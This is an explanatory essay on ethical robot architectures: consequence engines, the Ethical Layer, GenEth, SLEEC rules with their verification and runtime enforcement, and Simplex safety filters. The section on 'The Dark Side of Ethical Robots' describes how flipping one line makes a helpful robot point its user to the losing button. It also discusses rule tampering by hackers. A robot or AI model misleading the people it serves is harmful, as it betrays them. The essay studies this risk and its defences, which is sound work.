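Robot A saved at least one robot in about 58% of runs. In the 14 failures, it had clearly had time to save one. The videos showed it starting towards one robot, then turning towards the other, and losing so much time that it reached neither, which Winfield calls dithering.

The cause is that the engine has no memory of its earlier decisions and compares all the options afresh every half second. When two people are in equal danger, a tiny change in position can make either rescue look slightly better, so the engine's choice can change from one cycle to the next. In one failed run, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance by 10.5 seconds, which is enough time for nine or ten decisions. The successes were also partly luck, because the robots never started at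 exactly the same place or moment. Sometimes the engine detected one danger first, and A's position had already committed it to that rescue when the second danger appeared.

But the lack of memory also helps. The engine assumes that H will keep moving in a straight line at its present speed, which is never quite true. Starting again from fresh measurements every half second corrects the error before it grows. Any fix for dithering has to preserve this regular correction.

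A robot with two equally bad options could pick one at random and stick to it. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this in *The Robots of Dawn*. In their 2015 talk *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but called this "just as bad" because it replaces indecision with "uni-decision". That seems too harsh for this experiment, where sticking to either robot would probably have turned many of the 14 failures into single rescues. The criticism is fairer for a robot in the wider world, which should be free to help the second person if the first notices the hole and stops.

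One compromise is to let the robot switch actions only when the new option is better by a clear margin. Winfield's next design, developed with Dieter Vanderelst, includes such a margin.

Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should come from ethics rather than engineering. That is reasonable if the question is whom to save. But without a rule, the robot let both of them fall in 14 runs, so leaving it out did not make the robot neutral between the two. Engineers hardly need an ethicist to conclude that the robot should save one of them at random instead, since that would be better under nearly any ethical theory.

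### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield generalised the engine into a design they call the Ethical Layer, which divides the work among four modules.

The main controller proposes some options but may never propose the one that would help, so the generation module produces others. In a factory, for example, the module could always include the option of blocking someone who is approaching a dangerous machine.

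The prediction module predicts the outcome of each option. It can simulate the outcome, as the e-puck's engine did, or look it up in a stored table that links actions to results. A table needs less computing, but a simulation can predict correctly in situations nobody has encountered before. The module also contains a copy of the main controller, which translates goals and tasks into movements that the module can simulate.

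The evaluation module compares the predicted outcomes with the ethical rules. It produces either a number for ranking the options or a yes or no. It can then forbid an option, force the main controller to take one, or have the generation module produce more options.

The interpretation module would explain the result to an ordinary user, for example by telling her that the robot stopped her from entering a room because it was dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield did not build this module. They kept detailed logs of the layer's internal state, which an engineer can read, but their experiments don't show whether such a robot can justify its actions to the person it stopped.

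The experimenters tested the other three modules on two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. One had the Ethical Layer and the other played the human. Two small tables marked places A and B in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, and the experimenters could declare either place dangerous. About once a second, the layer inferred which table the human was heading for from the direction of its gaze. This was easy because the experimenters had programmed both robots to look at their destinations. The layer then evaluated up to five places its own robot could go: the two tables and three points along the human's expected path. It predicted that the two robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

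Each outcome received a safety score between 0 and 1 for each robot, based on how far from the danger it would end up. The evaluation module combined the scores to imitate Asimov's laws. If the human had given no order and was safe, meaning a score above 0.75, both the robot's and the human's scores counted. Otherwise, only the human's counted. The layer redirected the robot if the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

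Vanderelst and Winfield used the same program in all four experiments and changed only the destinations, the orders and the dangerous place:

| What they tested | Dangerous place | What the human did | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | B | Stood still | Gave up its goal, B, and went to A |
| Obedience | B | Stood still and ordered the robot to B | Went to B |
| Human safety | A | Walked towards A | Blocked the human, then went on to B |
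| Safety before obedience | A | Ordered the robot to B, then walked towards A | Blocked the human, then carried out the order |

To get in the human's way in the third experiment, the robot had to go closer to the danger than the human did. In a variant of the fourth, A was safe and B was dangerous, and the robot went straight to B as ordered. This confirmed that it disobeyed only when the human was at risk.

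The obedience result is less impressive than it looks, because once the human had given an order, the layer scored options only on the human's safety. The human was standing still, so every option scored the same, the layer did not interfere, and the main controller carried out the order. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, scored obedience explicitly. An option scores +1 for following an order and −1 for ignoring it, but the order stops counting if the human's safety score is 0.75 or lower.

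The 2017 version also changed the margin, so that the layer steps in only if the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This is a sensible way to stop it switching back and forth over trivial differences, but it could fail in the e-puck's dilemma. If two rescues score the same, neither meets the margin, and a robot that followed the rule strictly would continue with its original task.

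Vanderelst and Winfield had already tested the layer in 2016 with two humans, each walking towards a different dangerous place. The researchers expected a reasonable robot to stop the person closest to danger first and then go back for the other. Instead, the robot consistently saved the slower one, who was in less immediate danger. The layer added up the safety of both people for one action at a time, so it could not represent a two-step plan. When both humans walked at the same programmed speed, small random differences decided which one the robot went for.

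Vanderelst and Winfield hadn't foreseen this, and they say people could regard the behaviour as unethical. It's arguably a more worrying failure than the e-puck's dithering, which anyone watching could see was wrong. The Nao moved purposefully and rescued someone, so an observer would have had to compare several runs to notice that it was choosing the wrong person. Vanderelst and Winfield propose formal verification, which can search a program for unwanted behaviour before anyone uses it.

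The 2019 editorial *Machine Ethics* counts these two sets of robots together as one of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots known at the time.

### Turning a helpful robot against its user

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) built a version of the shell game to find out how hard it would be to turn a helpful robot against its owner. In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and invites a passer-by to bet on which. Suppose the passer-by has a robot, Walter, with X-ray vision, who can point to the right cup and stop its owner from choosing a wrong one.

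The experimenters used the two Naos again. The floor had two large buttons, left and right, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The correct button would bring a reward and the other a penalty. The experimenters told the assistant robot which was correct, but not the robot that played the human.

The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. For each of these five options, it predicted where both robots would end up. It worked out the human's intended button from the direction the human was moving, and assumed that a human who saw it point to a button would believe it and go there.

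The layer then scored each robot's predicted position with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. The constant t is the distance at which the score reaches one half, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Vanderelst and Winfield set β = 10 and t = 0.25.

If the human ends up on the wrong button, d is 0 and the exponent is −10 × (0 − 0.25) = 2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12.2, q = 1/13.2, or about 0.08. If the human ends up half a metre away, the exponent is −2.5 and e^−2.5 is about 0.08, so q = 1/1.08, or about 0.92. Half a metre therefore separates a very bad outcome from a very good one, and moving further away adds little to q.

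Let q_h be the human's score and q_e the assistant's own. A single line of the program combines them into the value q that the assistant tries to make as large as possible. Vanderelst and Winfield ran the game with three versions of that line:

| Version | The line | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = q_h | Does nothing | Waves and points to the correct button, and the human switches |
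| Competitive | q = q_e | Walks to the correct button and blocks the human | Walks to the correct button and ignores the human |
| Aggressive | q = −q_h | Points to the wrong button, and the human switches | Does nothing |

When a human is walking towards the wrong button, the assistant predicts a human score of about 0.08 if it does nothing and at least 0.92 if it points to the correct button, assuming the buttons are at least half a metre apart. The ethical version chooses the higher score and points. The aggressive version reverses the signs, giving about −0.08 and at most −0.92, so doing nothing becomes the better option. Both versions use the same simulation, options and model of the human. The aggressive version gains nothing from the human's loss and never goes to the correct button itself.

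Vanderelst and Winfield say the result is hardly surprising, since helping and harming someone both require predicting what will happen to them. They see three ways the change could come about. A dishonest manufacturer could build it in to exploit customers. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, which is a reason not to offer such settings. Finally, someone could hack the robot, which they consider the most serious risk because an attacker might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons.

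Vanderelst and Winfield consider rule authentication as one technical defence, in which the robot connects to a secure server to confirm that nobody has altered its ethical rules. In the 2016 draft of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a failed check disables the whole robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps running. A care robot that shuts down whenever the network fails could leave a patient without help, but if it kept running without its ethical rules, anyone able to block the connection could disable them. Vanderelst and Winfield think authentication is feasible but doubt that it would stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys.

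Both versions conclude that engineers can't prevent misuse by technical means alone, and that the problem needs regulation and law. The draft still advocates ethical robots, but the published paper concludes that, even with strong governance, the risks justify Winfield's doubts about ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots.

The first conclusion is hard to dispute, but the second doesn't follow from the experiment. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them, so an attacker could use those predictions even if the car had no ethical rules. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack ordinary robots too, but they argue that explicit rules make a robot far easier to turn into a weapon because they concentrate its behaviour in a few places. This is plausible, but the concentration also helps defenders, who can check a few lines for tampering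 much more easily than a large program.

The length of a code change is also a poor guide to how likely it is. Vanderelst and Winfield had full access to their own code, and nobody tried to break into the robot. Reversing one sign in the program for a car's brakes could be deadly too, so manufacturers keep the brakes and protect the program.

The danger also depends on what the checking layer can do. If an attacker reverses a layer that can only veto, it will block good actions and let bad ones through, but the main controller still has to propose the bad ones. A layer that can start its own actions lets a robot rescue someone, but it also makes the robot more dangerous if corrupted. The shell-game robot's layer had this ability, so the robot could mislead the human by pointing.

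Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend the responsible development of machines that make ethical judgements. They want to ask which kinds of machine suit which settings and purposes, instead of arguing for or against all of them. This seems the better way to use the Dark Side result. A tea-carrying robot with reversed rules could scald someone, while a fleet of cars with reversed rules could kill thousands. A designer has to compare the likelihood and severity of such harm with the harm the rules would prevent in normal use, but the experiment measured neither.

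### What a motion simulation leaves out

A robot can predict the consequences of its actions for a person only as accurately as it models that person. The 2017 version of the Ethical Layer assumed that the human would walk in a straight line, be safer further from the danger, stop within half a metre of the robot, and prefer the robot to follow orders. The shell-game robot also assumed that people believe whatever it points to. These assumptions held in the laboratory because the "human" was a robot programmed to behave that way. Real people might behave differently. For example, a toddler might run in circles, or an annoyed adult might push past the robot.

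The robot's speed advantage also helped. The Nao with the Ethical Layer could walk at about 8 centimetres per second, while the Nao that played the human managed about 3. Real people walk at well over a metre per second, so a robot would often have to act much earlier, when it is less clear where they are going. Calling out a warning might work better, but neither set of rescue experiments included speech as an option.

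Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that modelling people may be the hardest part of the design, but they argue that a robot with a narrow job needs only a narrow model. Their examples are a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts them. This is a good answer for routine work but a weaker one for emergencies, where people are most likely to do something the model doesn't cover.

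The engine can also choose only from the options it is given. Thirty points on a floor are enough for a wheeled robot, but the number of options rises steeply with the number of moving parts. An arm with seven joints and ten positions for each has ten million postures, and checking them all at the e-puck's rate of 60 options a second would take almost two days. Faster computers would reduce the time, but a designer would still need a way to choose which few options to simulate. Vanderelst and Winfield cite research suggesting that people consider only two or three strategies at once, and infer that a robot may not need many either. However, people usually draw on years of experience to come up with those strategies.

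Dennis and colleagues add that the engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless step will leave the robot with only bad options later. For instance, a robot might safely carry hot tea into a narrow hallway and then meet a child at one end and a grandfather with a walking frame at the other.

Other harms don't show up in a simulation of movement. A philosopher quoted on Robohub accepted that Winfield's robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, how its actions affect people, but distinguished this from being able to choose the right action all things considered. The experiments covered only physical danger, or a penalty that depended on where someone stood. A care robot with a camera might be about to enter the bathroom while the grandfather is washing. Nobody will collide with anything, so a score based on distance from danger is equally good whether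 the robot goes in or waits outside.

Designers could add a score for privacy, but the robot would have to determine who is in the room, what the camera records, who will see the pictures and whether the person has agreed to this. The right action also depends on the circumstances, since the robot should go in if the person has fallen. Dennis and colleagues say that their version of the engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, which is too simple for robots in the home, where privacy can conflict with the need to report a problem.

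The Ethical Layer doesn't have to get its predictions from a motion simulator, however. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine, an example from the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. If the patient refuses, the robot should keep reminding her only if the harm of missing the dose, or the benefit of taking it, is above a set threshold. Simulating her movements couldn't supply those figures, so a health worker would enter them in advance or the robot would look them up in a database. The layer can then apply the rule, but a person has already made the difficult judgement about how much harm justifies overriding her refusal.

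## Turning ethical principles into rules a robot can apply

In the medicine example, a health worker had to tell the robot how much harm would justify overriding a patient's refusal. The example comes from the Andersons, who wanted ethicists to supply such thresholds indirectly, by judging particular cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that turns those judgements into a general principle. In a later method from the University of York, a group of people write rules with exceptions in ordinary sentences instead of setting numerical thresholds.

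### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons think ethicists agree on the right action in many particular cases. They also think people agree more easily on how machines should treat them than on how to treat one another. The Andersons would not let a machine decide cases on which ethicists disagree.

For each case, an ethicist describes a situation with two possible actions and picks the better one. The ethicist also scores both actions on every duty involved, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and learns only from these differences.

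One of the Andersons' examples is a car that can take over from its driver. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid it. In the second, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane although nothing is in the way. Two duties matter here, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy:

| Case | Action | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
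| Avoiding an object | Leave the driver in control (better) | −1 | 1 |
| | Take control | −1 | −1 |
| | *Difference* | 0 | 2 |
| Drifting | Take control (better) | 1 | −1 |
| | Leave the driver in control | −1 | 1 |
| | *Difference* | 2 | −2 |

The principle has to accept both differences and reject their mirror images, (0, −2) and (−2, 2), which represent the wrong choices. GenEth begins with a principle that accepts everything. It then raises the lowest acceptable difference for each duty until the principle rejects the wrong choices. If it loses a right choice on the way, it adds an alternative clause to recover it. From these two cases, it learns that one action is preferable to another if

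(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

where Δ is the first action's score on a duty minus the second's. Leaving the first driver in control gives (0, 2), which satisfies the first clause. Taking control from the drifting driver gives (2, −2), which fails the first clause but satisfies the second. Both mirror images fail both clauses. In these cases, then, staying in lane outweighs autonomy when the two conflict, and autonomy decides when the lane makes no difference.

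The e-puck's engine combined its scores with fixed weights. The Andersons avoid fixed weights because they had proved in earlier work that linear weights can't capture how duties interact. Their method, GenEth, also detects a contradiction when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then name another duty or use a wider range of scores.

GenEth makes its principles as general as the cases allow, which has odd results when there are few cases. From six driving cases it produced a principle with five clauses. The last clause sets minimum differences for staying in lane, autonomy, speed and harm to people, but none for preventing collisions. If two actions differ only in that one is much worse at preventing a collision, each counts as preferable to the other under the principle, so they rank as equal. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything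 an assisted-driving system might do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. Adding one more case would probably fix this fault, though someone would first have to think of that case.

To test the principles, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed with GenEth on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. A majority supported GenEth's answer to every question. The most disputed domain concerned whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, which is close to the question the medicine robot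 faces.

### A care robot that ranks its actions

Dennis and Fisher describe a version of GenEth connected to a simulator for Nao robots. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report running the method on a real robot as well. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how the eldercare robot decides:

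1. It reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low, whether it is time for medicine and whether the patient has refused it.
2. A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, uses these facts to score six actions on seven duties. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient about medicine, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to waiting for a task.
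3. The learned principle compares the actions in pairs and sorts them, and the robot performs the one at the top.

Arkin's governor acts only after the main controller has proposed an action. In the Andersons' approach, the robot uses an ethical principle to choose everything it does, including when to charge. They argue that even basic choices have an ethical side, because just staying switched on uses energy and shortens a machine's life.

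Much of the ethical judgment in this design goes into the scores. Dennis and Fisher note that the duties range from readiness, which mostly concerns battery charge, to the far more abstract "good". They say GenEth can justify a choice by giving the clause that decided it and the scores it compared. But Liao and colleagues, who include both Andersons, say that the robot could not yet explain its actions, partly because the link between facts and scores was implicit in the tree. They propose rebuilding the robot's decisions as formal arguments that people could inspect.

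### Writing rules with exceptions

A person without training in ethics would struggle to say whether closing a curtain scores 1 or 2 for privacy, but could easily say when a robot should close one. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) build on this kind of knowledge by proposing SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) rules. Each rule has a default response and a list of exceptions. Each exception, called a hedge clause, begins with "unless" and usually replaces the default with another response.

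Their example is a robot that helps someone dress at home and keeps an eye on their well-being. A group that might include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers works through five stages:

1. They list the principles that matter for this robot, such as privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm. They can draw on moral philosophy, law, professional codes and religious or cultural customs.
2. They find a practical stand-in for each principle and link it to something the robot can do. For example, assent can stand in for autonomy, and the robot can hear assent through its voice recognition. These links suggest simple first rules.
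3. They look for concerns that each rule raises.
4. If principles conflict, they decide which matters more in this setting, and write a hedge clause.
5. They record which principles the new rule helps and harms, then take it back to stage 3.

People using the York method stop when nobody raises a new concern. The IEEE 7000 standard also has designers collect values from the people a system will affect, but those using the York method continue until they have rules for particular actions.

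Townsend and colleagues build up one rule about curtains, and note the cost of each exception:

| Situation | What the robot does | Helps | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks it to open the curtains | Opens them | Autonomy | |
| Unless the user is undressed | Refuses and explains why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Unless the user is highly distressed | Opens them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

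The second exception is debatable. A person upset enough to demand open curtains while undressed may regret it an hour later, and a human carer would probably fetch a dressing gown. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, use a version in which the robot warns the user before opening the curtains. This version is arguably better, which shows that a rule can pass through the whole procedure and still have room for improvement.

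The method makes such choices easy to see and dispute. Anyone can read the curtain rule and object to it, whereas someone objecting to GenEth's principle would have to start with the scores. But GenEth can rank two actions in a situation that no ethicist has judged, while a SLEEC rule applies only when its trigger occurs. Townsend and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept that sets aside many questions of feasibility, and they expect some disagreements to remain after it is used.

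### Finding clashes between rules

Rules that are sensible individually can still conflict. Under another of Townsend and colleagues' rules, the robot closes the curtains while it dresses someone, unless they are on the third floor or above. If a distressed user on the ground floor asks the robot to open the curtains halfway through dressing, this rule favours keeping them closed and another favours opening them.

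Researchers have built two main tools to find such problems, which Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe. SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs by model checking, which automatically examines every possible run of a model. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set into logic and looks for faults that may involve many rules at once. The tool's own paper, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), defines five:

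- A *vacuous conflict* is a rule that the robot can never trigger without breaking some rule.
- A *situational conflict* is a rule that leads to a clash in some situations.
- A *redundant* rule is one whose removal would not allow any new behaviour.
- An *over-restrictive* set makes some desirable behaviour impossible.
- An *insufficient* set lets the robot obey every rule and still do something undesirable.

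Calinescu and colleagues apply both tools to a care robot that can detect falls and smoke. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If someone is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during that time. SLEEC-TK found that these rules can conflict. If a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but must not call until four minutes have passed.

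One solution they suggest is to shorten the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the conflict but weakens the man's refusal even when there is no fire, because after a minute no rule stops the robot from calling against his wishes. An exception for smoke would have kept his refusal intact. The simplest fix may not be the fairest, so although the tool can detect that two rules conflict, people have to decide which one should give way.

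LEGOS-SLEEC found a worse fault in the fall rule. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when help matters most. The repair applies the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new way to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a third example, in which a patient's consent settings change while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. The new settings forbid the system to continue, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring. LEGOS-SLEEC traced the resulting deadlock to the two rules responsible.

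Finding these faults is useful because each could hurt or wrong someone, and none is obvious from a quick reading of the rules. But the tool detects an insufficient set of rules by checking it against a written list of undesirable behaviours, so it can't find a harm that nobody on the team has imagined.

### An exercise rule and its exceptions

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The robot guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. A rule in their syntax can start with a scope, such as training time, outside which it doesn't apply. The word AFTER delays a response, and WITHIN sets a deadline, with OTHERWISE giving a fallback if the robot misses it. In slightly simplified wording, this is the rule they use as their main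 example:

```
SCOPE training time
IF the patient is not exercising
   THEN display the next exercise AFTER 1 minute
UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions
   IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient
UNLESS the robot has already given encouragement
   IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how to go on
UNLESS the exercises have caused a physical problem
   IN WHICH CASE announce that the session is suspended
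   AND alert the nurse
```

Most people would probably take the last exception to mean that the robot calls a nurse whenever the exercises have hurt someone. The program works differently. Call the opening condition C₀ and the exceptions C₁, C₂ and C₃, with responses O₀ to O₃. The researchers wrote a template for turning rules into code, which for a rule with two exceptions amounts to this:

- if C₀ is true and C₁ is false, do O₀;
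- if C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, do O₁;
- if C₀, C₁ and C₂ are all true, do O₂.

The exceptions are nested, so the program considers each one only if all the earlier ones are true. Extending the same pattern to the exercise rule gives these results for a patient who isn't exercising:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
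| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourages the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks how to go on |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

A woman might complete all ten repetitions but strain her shoulder on the last one. C₁ would be false, so the program would never reach the question about physical problems, and a minute later the robot would show her the next exercise. If she had stopped at seven, the robot would have encouraged her to finish. The nurse comes only if she falls short and the robot has already encouraged her.

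De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot responds in proportion and tells a temporary loss of motivation from a real physical problem before it interrupts a session. They add that severe physical problems belong in the robot's normal mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules. This separation is reasonable for a patient who collapses. It is less convincing for the strained shoulder, which may not be severe enough to trigger the mission logic but is a good reason not to start another exercise. A small fix would be to add "and has no physical problem" to the opening condition and write a separate rule that calls the nurse.

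The same structure affects a mealtime rule. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds them, unless they are asleep, when it gently wakes them, unless they are in REM sleep, when it lets them sleep and informs the nurse. Under the final exception, the robot alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). With nested exceptions, the robot can send that alert only if the patient is in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat.

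Part of the trouble is that "unless" has no settled meaning when a rule chains several exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that an earlier reading, which treated "unless" as a kind of "or", becomes inconsistent in such rules. The nested reading follows *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into classical logic. In Calinescu and colleagues' version of the language, the outermost exception determines the response. This seems to mean that the last true exception applies even if the earlier ones are false, so the nurse would come to the woman with the strained shoulder. Casadei and colleagues' wording also suggests that the last true exception applies, but their formula requires all the earlier ones to be true as well. A carer who helps to write such a rule should therefore see a table of outcomes like the one above,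 because the wording alone doesn't determine what the robot will do.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

De Sanctis and colleagues' system, SLEEC@run.time, uses runtime enforcement, which means watching a system while it runs and correcting it when it departs from a specification. It wraps around the robot's existing software and repeats a loop:

1. *Monitor.* It collects sensor data and turns them into the conditions that the rules use. For example, a room at 26°C or more counts as "too warm".
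2. *Analyse.* It evaluates every rule against the current conditions.
3. *Plan.* It selects the responses that the rules require, which it calls obligations.
4. *Execute.* It translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's behaviour manager, the component that schedules what the robot does.

The researchers describe the aim using three kinds of state. In an *ethics-respectful* state, no rule has been triggered. In an *ethics-critical* state, at least one rule has been triggered, and the robot can return to a respectful state by carrying out its obligations. In an *ethics-disregarding* state, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot return to a respectful state. This can happen because the robot has no rules, because its rules leave something out, or because it fails to carry out an obligation.

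Something as minor as a patient pausing between two exercises puts the robot in an ethics-critical state, and it returns to a respectful state by showing the next exercise. The definition of a respectful state assumes that the rules are complete. If they aren't, the enforcer can't distinguish a harmful situation that triggers no rule from a harmless one.

Developers write the rules as an Abstract State Machine, a formal model that the computer can run directly. Before using it, they can simulate it with random inputs, look for rules that never apply and check conditions such as "never open and close the door at once". The model runs on its own server, so people can upload new rules while the robot is working, without changing the rest of its software. A centre could use this to adapt the rules to one patient's wishes or to correct a mistake the same afternoon. It also gives an attacker a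 convenient way to tamper with the rules. Arkin's governor required two-key permission for any change to its permanent rules, and a robot that accepts uploaded rules needs a similar safeguard.

Casadei and colleagues offer another way to run SLEEC rules. Programmers write a separate version of a task for each hedge clause, and the robot switches between versions as conditions change. This ties the rules more closely to the robot's code. SLEEC@run.time keeps the rules separate from that code, and its tasks override whatever the behaviour manager had planned.

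Leaving severe physical problems to the mission logic is not enough if the enforcer can overrule it. For example, the mission logic might detect that a patient is in serious pain and plan to end the session. If she has finished her repetitions, the enforcer will order the next exercise, which could displace the plan to stop. Designers could prevent this by ending the "training time" scope as soon as the mission logic detects an emergency, but they would have to connect the two systems deliberately.

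### What 750 correct answers prove

De Sanctis and colleagues first asked four experts whether a draft of the rules was clear, correct and complete. The experts' improvements led to the final set of nine. One expert helped to add a rule for patients who complain of tiredness during exercise, and another refined it. They also disagreed about whether refusing to share a patient's data without consent protects autonomy or merely follows the law. But all four were academics in or near computer science who had published on SLEEC methods, and the researchers recruited them by convenience. They were well placed to notice a badly formed rule, but less so to judge how patients would feel about one, such as the rule that the robot must refuse them food between meals unless their blood sugar is low.

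The researchers then generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions in the rules. They worked out the expected obligations for each case from the rules and the formal meaning of SLEEC, and the system's output matched them in all 750 cases. A small wheeled TurtleBot 4 stood in for the care robot, and the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation. A test program supplied the conditions directly, so no camera had to recognise a tired patient or count repetitions.

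This is good evidence that the software follows the rules, but it can't show that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, if a test case describes a patient in pain who has finished her repetitions, the expected answer is the next exercise, and the robot passes by showing it.

The rule for starting a session has a fault that such a test would also miss, because a robot that followed the faulty rule perfectly would get full marks in any test based on it. Under the rule as printed, the robot asks permission to keep the door open if the room is too warm, unless it has not asked for permission, in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, this means the robot may ask only if it has already asked. This is probably a wording error, since two further rules deal with the patient's answer.

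After conditions changed, an obligation took 76.1 milliseconds to arrive on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and passing messages and updating data took most of the rest. This is fast enough for speaking to a patient or bringing a meal, but an arm moving at one metre per second travels about 8 centimetres in the average time.

To test how the system scales, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Sets with around 300 clauses took up to about 300 milliseconds. The largest published set they considered, for a car, has 39 rules with one or two clauses each, and an artificial set of similar size took 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem unless people write far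 more exceptions than they have so far, which they might do to cover the many situations that can arise in a rehabilitation centre.

The trial on a real robot was much smaller and tested only the exercise rule. It used ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics. ARI responded correctly to the conditions it was given, for example by showing an exercise or asking the user how to continue. The prototype did not yet support time limits, so the trial could not test the one-minute rest. De Sanctis and colleagues reasonably describe the trial as showing that the approach is technically feasible.

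### Rules that leave something out

Even if a robot detects every condition correctly and follows every rule, a rule can be wrong, like the one that makes the robot give another exercise to a patient with a strained shoulder. The rules can also omit situations that matter. The nine rules cover training, meals and requests for data, but not a patient who starts crying during lunch or a visitor who begins to film the session.

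When no rule covers a situation, the robot's behavior depends on the system's default. Arkin's governor keeps the robot from firing, while SLEEC@run.time lets it continue its mission unchecked.

Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can list every exception. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They also cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could even formulate a fully qualified moral rule, let alone learn it or reason with it. They therefore propose stopping when further work would no longer increase confidence in the rules. When that happens depends on who is doing the work, since four software researchers may run out of concerns long before a physiotherapist does.

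Calinescu and colleagues list how to tell when a rule set is sufficient as an open problem, and call for formal criteria for when to stop developing the rules. Until such criteria exist, a robot's operators can watch how its rules work in practice and repair them, which is much easier if the rules are replaceable. The operators have to watch for problems themselves, because an enforcer can't report a problem that none of its rules covers. If the people involved can't agree on the rules, or the robot can't have the abilities the rules require, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project and regard that as a good outcome.

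## Safety filters on speed and movement

A safety filter is a checking layer that works at the level of movement. It changes a motor command only as much as needed to keep the robot within a safe region. It uses distances, speeds and angles rather than the ethical vocabulary of SLEEC rules, such as "patient", "assent" and "distressed".

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex design is for systems whose main controller is too complex to verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but may have faults, and the other is slow but proven correct. A small checker tests whether the fast program's output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

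A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. A Simplex monitor therefore uses an easier test. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the robot carried out the command. If so, the command goes ahead, and otherwise the simple controller takes over. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that older control laws, written for the 747, can handle.

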